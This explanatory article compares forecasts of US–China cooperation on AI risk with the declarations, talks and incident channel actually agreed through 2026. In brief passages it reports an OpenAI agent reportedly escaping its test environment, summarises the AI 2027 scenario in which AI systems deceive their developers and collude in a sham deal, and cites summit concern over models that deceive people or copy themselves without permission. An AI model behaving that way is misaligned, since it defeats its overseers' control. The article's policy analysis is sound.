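# Predictions of US–China cooperation on AI risk compared with the agreements actually reached

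## The question and the kinds of agreement two governments can make

Since 2023, statesmen, AI researchers, journalists and forecasters have tried to predict whether the United States and China would agree on limiting the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 both governments endorsed a declaration on AI safety alongside many other countries. In 2024 their officials held one meeting on AI, in Geneva, and later that year their presidents made a statement about AI and nuclear weapons. Officials did not meet on AI again for more than two years after Geneva. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks in 2026 and agreed to set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents. As of early December 2026, no binding treaty exists.

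Whether the predictions were right depends on what counts as an agreement and what counts as a prediction. Writers on the subject often use both terms loosely.

### Why these two countries

People single out the United States and China because their companies build the most capable AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, called the two countries the "AI superpowers" but said America was still the undisputed leader, Semafor reported.

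The American lead over China in AI is short. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, collected that spring's estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at roughly seven months. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, the best American models scored 79.2% and the best Chinese ones 78.8%, though the gap was wider on expert-level tasks. With a lead of only months, a Chinese company may soon be able to release whatever an American company builds and decides to hold back, so neither country can contain a dangerous capability for long by acting alone.

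### The dangers an agreement might cover

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering talks on AI risks. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* summarised these risks as unexpected behaviour by models, autonomous military systems, and misuse by "non-state actors" (terrorists, criminals and anyone else outside government) using powerful open-source tools.

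Misuse was the most pressing of these in 2026, largely because of Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic at first released only to a small group of vetted users. According to Geopolitechs, Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in software and quickly wrote working attacks on them. Biological weapons are the other common worry. R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Chinese experts had raised the combination of AI and biology with him as a real concern. He doubted that the two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive.

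Military AI poses a different kind of danger because the governments themselves would cause the harm. *Steps toward AI governance*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes how both armed forces are building AI into their equipment for tasks such as reconnaissance and surveillance. If one side's system mistook a naval exercise for the start of an attack and responded, and the other side's system reacted to that response, a clash could grow faster than commanders could check what had happened. People who favour talks have no settled view of where agreement would come most easily. The think tank CNAS (2026) called military AI the most tractable subject because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Its analysts thought misuse would be harder to discuss because of mutual distrust over COVID-19 and Beijing's use of AI against dissidents. Ryan Hass, who directs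 the China centre at Brookings, saw more energy behind cyber threats and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. American experts discuss whether models might learn to deceive people, or might use outside resources without permission once they have tools and access to an open network. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

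The two sides mean different things by "AI safety". The Geopolitechs article, whose writer has attended unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, reports that the Americans were mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The Chinese participants focused on current issues, such as American restrictions on chips, content rules and copyright in training data. But one Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China wanted talks to cover loss of control and red lines for AI in nuclear command, as well as cyberattacks and fraud.

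### Why rivals might agree at all

Edelman told Brookings that the context for contact between the United States and China is one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He cited the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union were sometimes able to hold talks on matters that threatened both.

For AI, the argument from interest is roughly the one Geopolitechs makes. One country's controls fail unless the other has them too, because a criminal network can get what it wants from whichever country has not restricted its most dangerous models. If Washington requires a safety review before a model's release, American companies slow down and Chinese ones catch up, so Washington has a reason to want a similar requirement in China. A serious accident would also spread beyond the country where it began.

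These considerations give each government a reason to want restraint from the other, but a much weaker reason to accept restraint itself. Most of the disagreement lies in that difference. According to the same article, many Chinese analysts find it hard to believe in American safety proposals while Washington tightens its export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. Semafor found that some critics in Washington believe a dialogue could backfire.

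Bessent's answer is that the two governments can compete and still reach agreements. In an interview after the presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that competition had no bearing on whether a human should take part in launching a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

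Geopolitechs observes that governments have tended to act after a shock. The Cuban Missile Crisis came before the treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation, and the Chernobyl disaster came before the rules on reporting nuclear accidents. The pattern is suggestive, but a fair test would also have to count the shocks that led to no agreement.

### A scale of agreement

On 25 September 2026, as Xi's state visit to Washington ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. A day later, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Both accounts were accurate, but they used "agreement" for different things, so a forecast of "an agreement" that month could have been counted as either right or wrong.

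The scale below runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What it is | What would show that the two countries had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration with many others | A public text that governments endorse without legal obligation | Both countries stand on the published list of endorsers |
| 2. Official talks | A meeting on AI between serving officials who speak for their governments | Both governments confirm that the meeting took place and that AI was its subject |
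| 3. Joint statement by the two leaders | A commitment that both presidents make in public, in matching terms | The same commitment appears in both governments' accounts |
| 4. Working channel | A standing line between known offices, with rules for its use | Both sides name the offices, and a test message or a real warning has passed between them |
| 5. Binding treaty | A written agreement that binds both states under international law | A signed text exists and has entered into force, usually after ratification |
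| 6. Treaty with verification | A binding treaty that also gives each side ways to check that the other keeps it | The checks have begun |

The kinds of agreement are ordered by how firmly they bind a government, but a more binding agreement doesn't necessarily do more good. A modest communication channel that officials use in a crisis could matter more than a treaty on a minor subject. Governments also don't have to move through the kinds in order.

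Declarations and treaties are the easiest kinds of agreement to tell apart by definition. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as generally non-binding, though it may carry political or moral force. It describes a treaty as legally binding whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "convention" can be a treaty. Newspapers often write that a country "signed" a declaration, which makes it sound more like a treaty.

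Joint statements are harder to confirm because the public usually learns of them through readouts, which are each government's own published account of a meeting and may differ. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, says that Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions. Until Beijing publishes the commitment on military decisions, outsiders have only the American account of it.

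The two governments even use different names for the technology. The Trump administration's 2026 texts call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list of the summit's results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The "SI Dialogue" in American documents and the "AI Dialogue" in Chinese ones are the same talks.

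Announcing a channel is also easier than opening one. Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. By the test in the table, an agreement to create a channel still counts as a joint statement.

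### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks" by who attends. In Track I, or official diplomacy, serving officials meet and speak for their governments. Track II brings together scholars, former officials or company staff who speak only for themselves. In Track 1.5, serving officials join an otherwise unofficial meeting. The scale covers only Track I, because nobody in the other two can commit a government to anything.

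That weakness is also the reason for holding Track II meetings. Participants can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability", as Edelman put it to Brookings. They also have time that officials lack for long discussions and detailed studies. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits it with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. It matters whether a prediction about "US–China dialogue" means official or unofficial talks, because unofficial talks continued throughout the years when official ones stood still.

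### Forecasts, proposals and conditional claims

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, and it can be checked if it names an event and a date. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials expected to meet before Xi's visit to the United States, then planned for 24 September. On 24 September China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held an AI dialogue during a recent round of trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" without giving a date or an event, so its forecast is too vague to check. Forecasting platforms avoid this vagueness by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the answer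 to a question was yes or no. They can then grade forecasts with a measure such as the Brier score, which compares the stated probability with the outcome.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the new talks should stay a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything resembling arms control. This is a proposal, a claim that something should happen, so events cannot prove it wrong. Even if the governments had opened arms control negotiations the next day, the advice might still have been good.

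A conditional claim is a prediction that one thing will happen if another does. The researchers at Tsinghua CISS made one when they warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments matched their actions to their stated aims. Such a claim can be tested only if its condition comes true, and otherwise it counts neither for nor against the person who made it.

Forecasts, proposals and conditional claims are easily confused in ordinary prose. An invented example is "Washington and Beijing will have to sign an AI treaty before these systems get out of hand." A journalist may read this as a forecast and run the headline "Expert predicts US–China treaty". The speaker may have meant that the two governments ought to sign one. A third reader could take it to mean that they will sign if the systems become frightening enough. If no treaty is signed, the forecast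 is wrong, but the proposal is unaffected, and the conditional claim remains untested until the systems become that frightening. Because "will have to" allows all three readings, the speaker can switch between them after the outcome is known.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **1 November 2023:** The United States and China endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, with 26 other countries and the European Union.
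- **15 November 2023:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in California, agree to start official talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
- **16 November 2024:** Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **11 February 2025:** China endorses the statement of the Paris AI summit; the United States does not.
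- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump visits Beijing, and the two leaders agree to start government talks on AI.
- **September 2026:** Officials hold an AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States.
- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to set up an incident channel.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI.
- **Mid-December 2026:** Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

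## What people predicted, and the reasons they gave

In October 2023, before American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Biden and Xi to begin them in person, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in San Francisco in November. Henry Kissinger had negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. Their article, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, mostly proposes cooperation rather than predicting it, and its predictions are largely gloomy.

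### A narrow window for two powers

Kissinger and Allison wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They argued that while this lasted, the two governments had "a narrow window of opportunity" to set guidelines between themselves.

Kissinger and Allison cited the Cold War as evidence that enemies can use such a window. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Each also feared that terrorists might get a weapon on the other's territory, so each had a selfish reason to explain how it guarded its own. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their citizens from fallout. They brought about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limited missile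 defences in 1972. In Kissinger and Allison's account, the two governments began to find these shared interests while each was still doing everything it could to get ahead.

They asked Biden and Xi for private talks rather than a treaty. Each president would tell the other how he judged the risks, what his government was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A panel of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. Formal negotiations would come later, along with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

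Kissinger and Allison expected more ambitious proposals to fail, such as Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global regulator. They thought all of these would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. In their reading of history, no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They pointed to 1946, when the Soviet representative flatly rejected an American plan to hand all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority.

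They were more hopeful about discussion. After talking with government scientists in both countries, they were confident that the kind they proposed could be "highly productive". But they found it "difficult to be optimistic" that today's leaders would handle AI as well as earlier leaders had handled nuclear weapons.

Kissinger and Allison's own list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons weakens the Cold War precedent. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. Outsiders can hardly observe what happens in an AI laboratory, which makes AI harder to monitor than warheads, which are physical objects that can be counted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came 23 years after Hiroshima. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints on AI before machines began to set their own objectives. Some experts expected that within five years, by about the end of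 2028, which would give the two governments roughly a fifth of the time that the treaty took.

A year later, in *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) still treated nuclear weapons as the most recent case analogous to AI and recommended the earlier article as a starting point. He conceded that nobody had confident answers about AI's risks.

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* gave an early reply based on the export controls that the United States had imposed in October 2022. Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while trying to stop China from getting the means to build advanced AI, which the article called "an unlikely proposition". The Soviet Union was not in that position when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, because it already had nuclear weapons.

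### Hopes that rest on awareness

Other hopeful writers were less specific. Two months before Kissinger and Allison, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) asked in *The AI Power Paradox* whether states could learn to govern AI in time. Ian Bremmer runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman was then head of the AI company Inflection. They opened with an imagined 2035 in which AI systems run hospitals and battle each other in court. The scene conveys urgency but can't be scored as a forecast of what Washington and Beijing would sign.

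Some optimism came from people who follow AI safety in China. On 9 May 2024, five days before officials met in Geneva, the Carnegie Council released an interview with Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The summary of the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) says that China's government and AI researchers know the risks well and are working on them, and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible".

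That "therefore" skips a step, because two governments can both understand a danger and still fail to agree on what each should give up. "Quite possible" is also too weak to test, because it could still be true if no coordination followed.

### The case for winning first

Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, published a five-part plan for AI in June 2023, none of which involves talking to Beijing. He wrote that China's Communist Party sees AI purely as a way to control populations and intends to spread that use abroad through telecoms networks, loans and apps. He thought the greatest risk from AI was that China would dominate it. His answer, which he credited to Ronald Reagan, was "We win, they lose." Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) quoted his closing call for "absolute global dominance" by American and Western AI.

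Andreessen also gave a reason to doubt that limits on AI could work. He wrote that plutonium is hard to get, but AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses, so a world government would have to watch every computer to enforce a ban. He was arguing against a ban, but the same point would count against many treaties. It seems to conflict with Kissinger and Allison's observation that only two countries could train the best models. Perhaps both are right, since anyone can study the mathematics but very few can pay for the data centres, and enforcing a treaty would require watching only those few. The critic Alan Jacobs pointed out in his annotations to the essay that Andreessen gets richer as AI succeeds, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

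Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case in *The Free World Must Prevail* in 2024. He thought that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If AI improved fast enough, he wrote, a lead of months might be decisive, and the winner might even be able to disable its rival's nuclear weapons.

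This led Aschenbrenner to call hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" and the odds of a good enough one "slim". His main reason was "breakout", in which one country secretly breaks the deal and wins before the other can respond. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s could survive some cheating, because each side kept thousands of weapons and a few extra would have changed little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, since the first country to rebuild them would dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner believed that a limit on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way.

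Aschenbrenner expected a stable agreement only after one side was well ahead. Once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race, he wanted it to offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expected China to negotiate because it would have no better option. In Kissinger and Allison's account of the Cold War, by contrast, the two sides learned restraint when neither could escape the other's weapons.

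Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took a milder view. He said in a February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), that he was "relatively skeptical" about the prospects of working with China but thought the United States should try. He had heard that an American delegation, which he said he was not part of, had found little Chinese interest in AI safety. He could imagine treaties or aspirational goals making things perhaps 10% safer, which he considered worth having.

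Amodei told Schneider that the two countries would, by default, race to build the technology as fast as they could. A government can bind all of its own companies with one law, but no authority has that power over both the United States and China. He therefore favoured export controls to widen the American lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe. He thought compelling evidence that AI threatened every country might change the two countries' behaviour. He didn't believe that anyone had such evidence yet, but he expected to learn a lot over the next year to eighteen months. He told those who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence.

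The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the conditions for a pause that Anthropic was describing by 2026. Several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had done so. The article argues that the race can't slow down, partly because there is too little time to build a system for coordinating and verifying a pause.

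Some opponents went further and called an agreement harmful. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they say is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. Judging an agreement unwise doesn't imply that they thought it unlikely, since people seldom warn against something they consider impossible.

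### A scenario with a race and a deal

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the near future with two endings. The writers said they aimed for "predictive accuracy" and weren't recommending either ending. But they also called the story one of many possible futures, so it would be unfair to judge every event in it as a forecast.

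In August 2027 of the story, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, and American companies together have 70%. Chinese officials fear defeat and approach American diplomats about arms control, but make no progress. The story then splits depending on whether the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, keeps racing after it finds signs that its AI is deceiving it.

AI 2027 predicts that if OpenBrain races, the leading Chinese project will be three months behind by November. In this scenario, China's leader fears losing control of AI as well as losing to America, and he offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. Both countries then build up new weapons until 2029, when they make peace and hand power to a jointly designed AI. The deal is a sham arranged by the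 American and Chinese AI systems, which no longer serve the people who built them.

If OpenBrain slows down, it gives up its lead to make its AI safer, and by December 2027 the two countries have systems of similar ability. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides think they can build ways to check compliance. But neither government is convinced that these checks would guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to be seen giving in, so they agree on nothing. In February 2028 the president chooses "We win, they lose", and a note in the scenario cites Andreessen for the phrase. In AI Futures Project's summary of this ending, the Chinese AI, by then superintelligent and outside its makers' control, later makes a deal to cooperate with the stronger American side in return for resources in deep space.

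In both of the scenario's endings, human negotiators fail to reach an agreement during the months when one might have kept people in charge. AI systems are parties to the later deals, and anyone who cites the scenario as a forecast of a US–China deal should say so.

The writers also differ from the other sceptics about which country would refuse a deal. In their story, the leading country refuses and the one behind pleads for one. Aschenbrenner expected the leading country to offer a deal, and Amodei had heard that the Chinese were the ones who weren't interested.

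In the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The writers call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think it plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check on them.

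### The argument from shared danger

None of the hopeful writers set out their reasoning as a formal argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Some dangers from AI would harm both countries, wherever they began.
2. Neither country can protect itself from these dangers alone.
3. Both governments believe this.
4. Some precautions would cost either country little in its contest with the other.
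5. Rivals in this position usually manage to agree on such precautions, as Washington and Moscow did.

Conclusion: the United States and China will agree on at least some precautions.

There is some evidence that both governments see a common danger. Brookings reported in July 2026 that both had recognised, even when relations were tense, that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. The case for drawing a general rule from the Cold War is weaker because it relies on a single pair of rivals, and even they failed to agree in 1946 on a plan that would have barred both from having their own nuclear weapons.

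### The argument from the race

The sceptics' reasoning comes mostly from Aschenbrenner.

1. The country that leads in the most advanced AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. A lead of months may be enough, so a country that broke an agreement in secret could win before its rival caught up.
3. Neither country can be sure that the other is keeping its word.
4. Governments would sooner run a shared and uncertain risk than accept domination by a rival.

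Conclusion: neither country will accept a limit that slows its most advanced AI.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends mostly on how large an advantage the leader in AI would gain, which is also the premise with the least evidence. America's lead of seven or eight months in spring 2026 had given it nothing like the advantage it had over Iraq. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that he was writing about superintelligence, which nobody has built. His premise may be true, but there is little way to check it until someone builds such a system.

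The two conclusions are compatible. Both arguments allow for a direct line for reporting accidents, because neither country would fall behind by setting one up. A pause in frontier development, however, would put at risk the advantage both countries are competing for. Setting up a direct line therefore wouldn't refute Aschenbrenner, and the lack of a treaty doesn't refute everyone who hoped for cooperation. An event would help decide between the arguments only if it bore on one of their premises.

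| Event | Premise it tests | Result that would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| A serious AI accident or attack begins in one country | The danger is shared, and neither country can protect itself alone | The other country contains the harm without help |
| Both governments learn of such an accident | Rivals who see a common danger usually agree on precautions | They still refuse to talk or to share warnings |
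| A laboratory in one country has an accident that it could hide | Some precautions cost little in the contest | Its government stays silent to protect its position |
| One country leads in superintelligence by a year or more | The leader gains a decisive advantage | The other country keeps its military and economic standing |
| The two countries try out inspections or chip tracking | Neither can be sure that the other is keeping its word | Each detects violations that the other staged as a test |
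| Leaders consider a slowdown while they are only months apart | Governments prefer a shared risk to domination by a rival | Both accept the slowdown and keep to it |

### Whether frightening evidence would help

Amodei hoped that compelling evidence of danger might bring the two governments together. But Aschenbrenner argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also see that the technology determines which country is more powerful. A demonstration that frightens both presidents could therefore make each of them want the system more.

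Which of them is right depends on whether governments believe they can control what they build. If each government trusts its own scientists to keep control, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each does best by continuing while the other stops, so each will be tempted to cheat even though both would be safer if neither did. If both instead expect whoever builds superintelligence to lose control of it, a country gains nothing by racing alone, and each would stop if it could be sure that the other would too. This is an assurance problem, which is much easier to solve because the governments need confidence in each other but neither gives up an advantage by stopping.

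Mark Brakel challenged Aschenbrenner on this point, warning that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) might not be controllable. He argued that cooperation with China would serve American interests much better than rivalry. If he is right about control, winning the race wouldn't bring the advantage that motivates it. An AI-assisted cyberattack directed by people would then do little to bring about an agreement, because it shows only that AI is powerful, but a system escaping its developers might do a great deal, because it would be evidence that they can't control it.

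Racing may also create some of the distrust that the race argument relies on. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step to defend itself and another sees it as aggression. Export controls are a likely example. Amodei wanted them to allow more time for safety, but Beijing may see them only as an attempt to hold China down and respond by racing harder. A prediction of rivalry could then help cause the rivalry. The prediction could still be true, but a later failure to agree wouldn't prove that agreement had been impossible from the start.

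### What would have shown each claim wrong

Few of these writers named a date, so most dates in the table come from what they wrote about the pace of AI. Several claims are proposals or value judgements, and for those the table gives a factual belief that each depends on.

| Who and when | Claim | What would have shown it wrong | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | The West should seek dominance, because China wants AI only for control | No event can refute the strategy. Costly Chinese limits on AI for the sake of safety would count against the belief about China | No date |
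| Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023 | States may or may not learn to govern AI in time | Nothing, since it is a question | Their opening scene is set in 2035 |
| Kissinger and Allison, October 2023 | Leading states won't accept a pause, a ban or a world regulator | The United States and China both submit to one | No date; their sense of urgency points to about 2028 |
| Kissinger and Allison, October 2023 | Talks between the leaders and among scientists can be "highly productive" | The talks take place as proposed and neither government uses anything from them | No date |
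| The Strategist, after the Kissinger–Allison article | China is unlikely to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while US controls target it | China joins such an effort with the controls still in force | No date |
| Carnegie Council, May 2024 | Coordination is "quite possible" | Almost nothing, since failure to coordinate doesn't prove that it was impossible | No date |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A good enough safety treaty is unlikely while the race is close | Both countries sign one and keep it while they are only months apart | Before superintelligence; he suggested about 2027 for human-level AI |
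| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | China will take a deal once the United States is clearly winning | The United States makes the offer from a clear lead and China refuses | Untested until such a lead exists |
| Brakel, in reply to Aschenbrenner | Cooperation serves American interests better than rivalry | One country builds superintelligence, keeps control of it and gains the advantage that Aschenbrenner described | No date |
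| Amodei, February 2025 | Without compelling new evidence of danger, the two countries will race | Both slow their most advanced work by agreement, with no such evidence | 2030 at the latest, the end of the period he called critical |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | In the story, Washington turns down a Chinese offer of a pause | China makes a serious offer and Washington accepts | End of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | The race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender | Superintelligence arrives and the rivals carry on side by side without any of these | Some time after superintelligence |
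| Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026 | AI arms control would be a disastrous mistake | An agreement stays in force for years without weakening the United States | Untested until an agreement exists |

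## Declarations the two countries signed with others

A few weeks after Kissinger and Allison called for private talks between the two presidents, the United States and China joined many other governments in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. Governments have produced many such texts since 2023, and the United States and China have both endorsed nearly half of the main ones.

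### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly asked Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation because she believed that Beijing treated AI as a means of state control. Sunak argued in a speech on 26 October that no strategy for AI could be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. A statement of principle was therefore about the most that anyone had reason to expect, and it was unclear whether China would sign one.

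*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official text, ends with a list that includes China and the United States among 28 countries and the European Union. The text calls the parties on the list the "countries represented" and has no signatures. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

The most quoted passage concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models' capabilities. They were concerned about both misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Beijing's endorsement of a warning about catastrophe had some significance because Chinese experts often prefer to discuss more immediate issues.

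The declaration does not oblige governments to take any specific action. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to handle dangerous capabilities. They agree to build risk-based policies but accept that these may differ with national circumstances. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. The only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024.

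Because the Bletchley declaration was so loose, it is a poor test of earlier predictions. The Strategist had doubted that China would help stop the spread of dangerous AI while under American export controls. China endorsed the declaration with those controls in force, but the declaration contained no request for such help, so the endorsement does not test the prediction. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of leaders that did not include China discussed how governments might test new models.

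### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most precise language of the series. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers pledged to help identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had in mind models that could give terrorists or other non-state actors real help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

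Ministers of 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union agreed to this statement. China was not among them, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to talk about AI eight days earlier. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration the day before, again without China. The same group issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The governments at Bletchley had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research, but this early step towards one did not include China.

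The two countries reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China supported the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign it, DW (2025) reported. The French presidency counted 58 signatory countries, including China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance, three weeks into the new administration, warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not appear to regulate anything. It covers only civil uses, and much of it concerns digital divides and the UN's development goals.

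Both countries endorsed the declaration that followed the New Delhi summit in February 2026. An Indian government release carried by Greater Kashmir (2026) names them both and lists the declaration's seven themes, which include "secure and trusted AI", economic growth, AI for science and worker training. The first count of endorsers was 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put the total at 91. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the text contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

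The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said in a speech at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States then endorsed the declaration, presumably because it did not consider it a form of global governance.

### At the United Nations

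In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China and more than 100 other countries co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither covers military uses. The Chinese resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which is hard to reconcile with the export controls that the United States kept in place.

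The Assembly went further in August 2025, creating a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings at which all member states can discuss policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the resolution creating them passed by consensus. The American delegate could have forced a vote on it, as she did that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, where hers was the only vote against.

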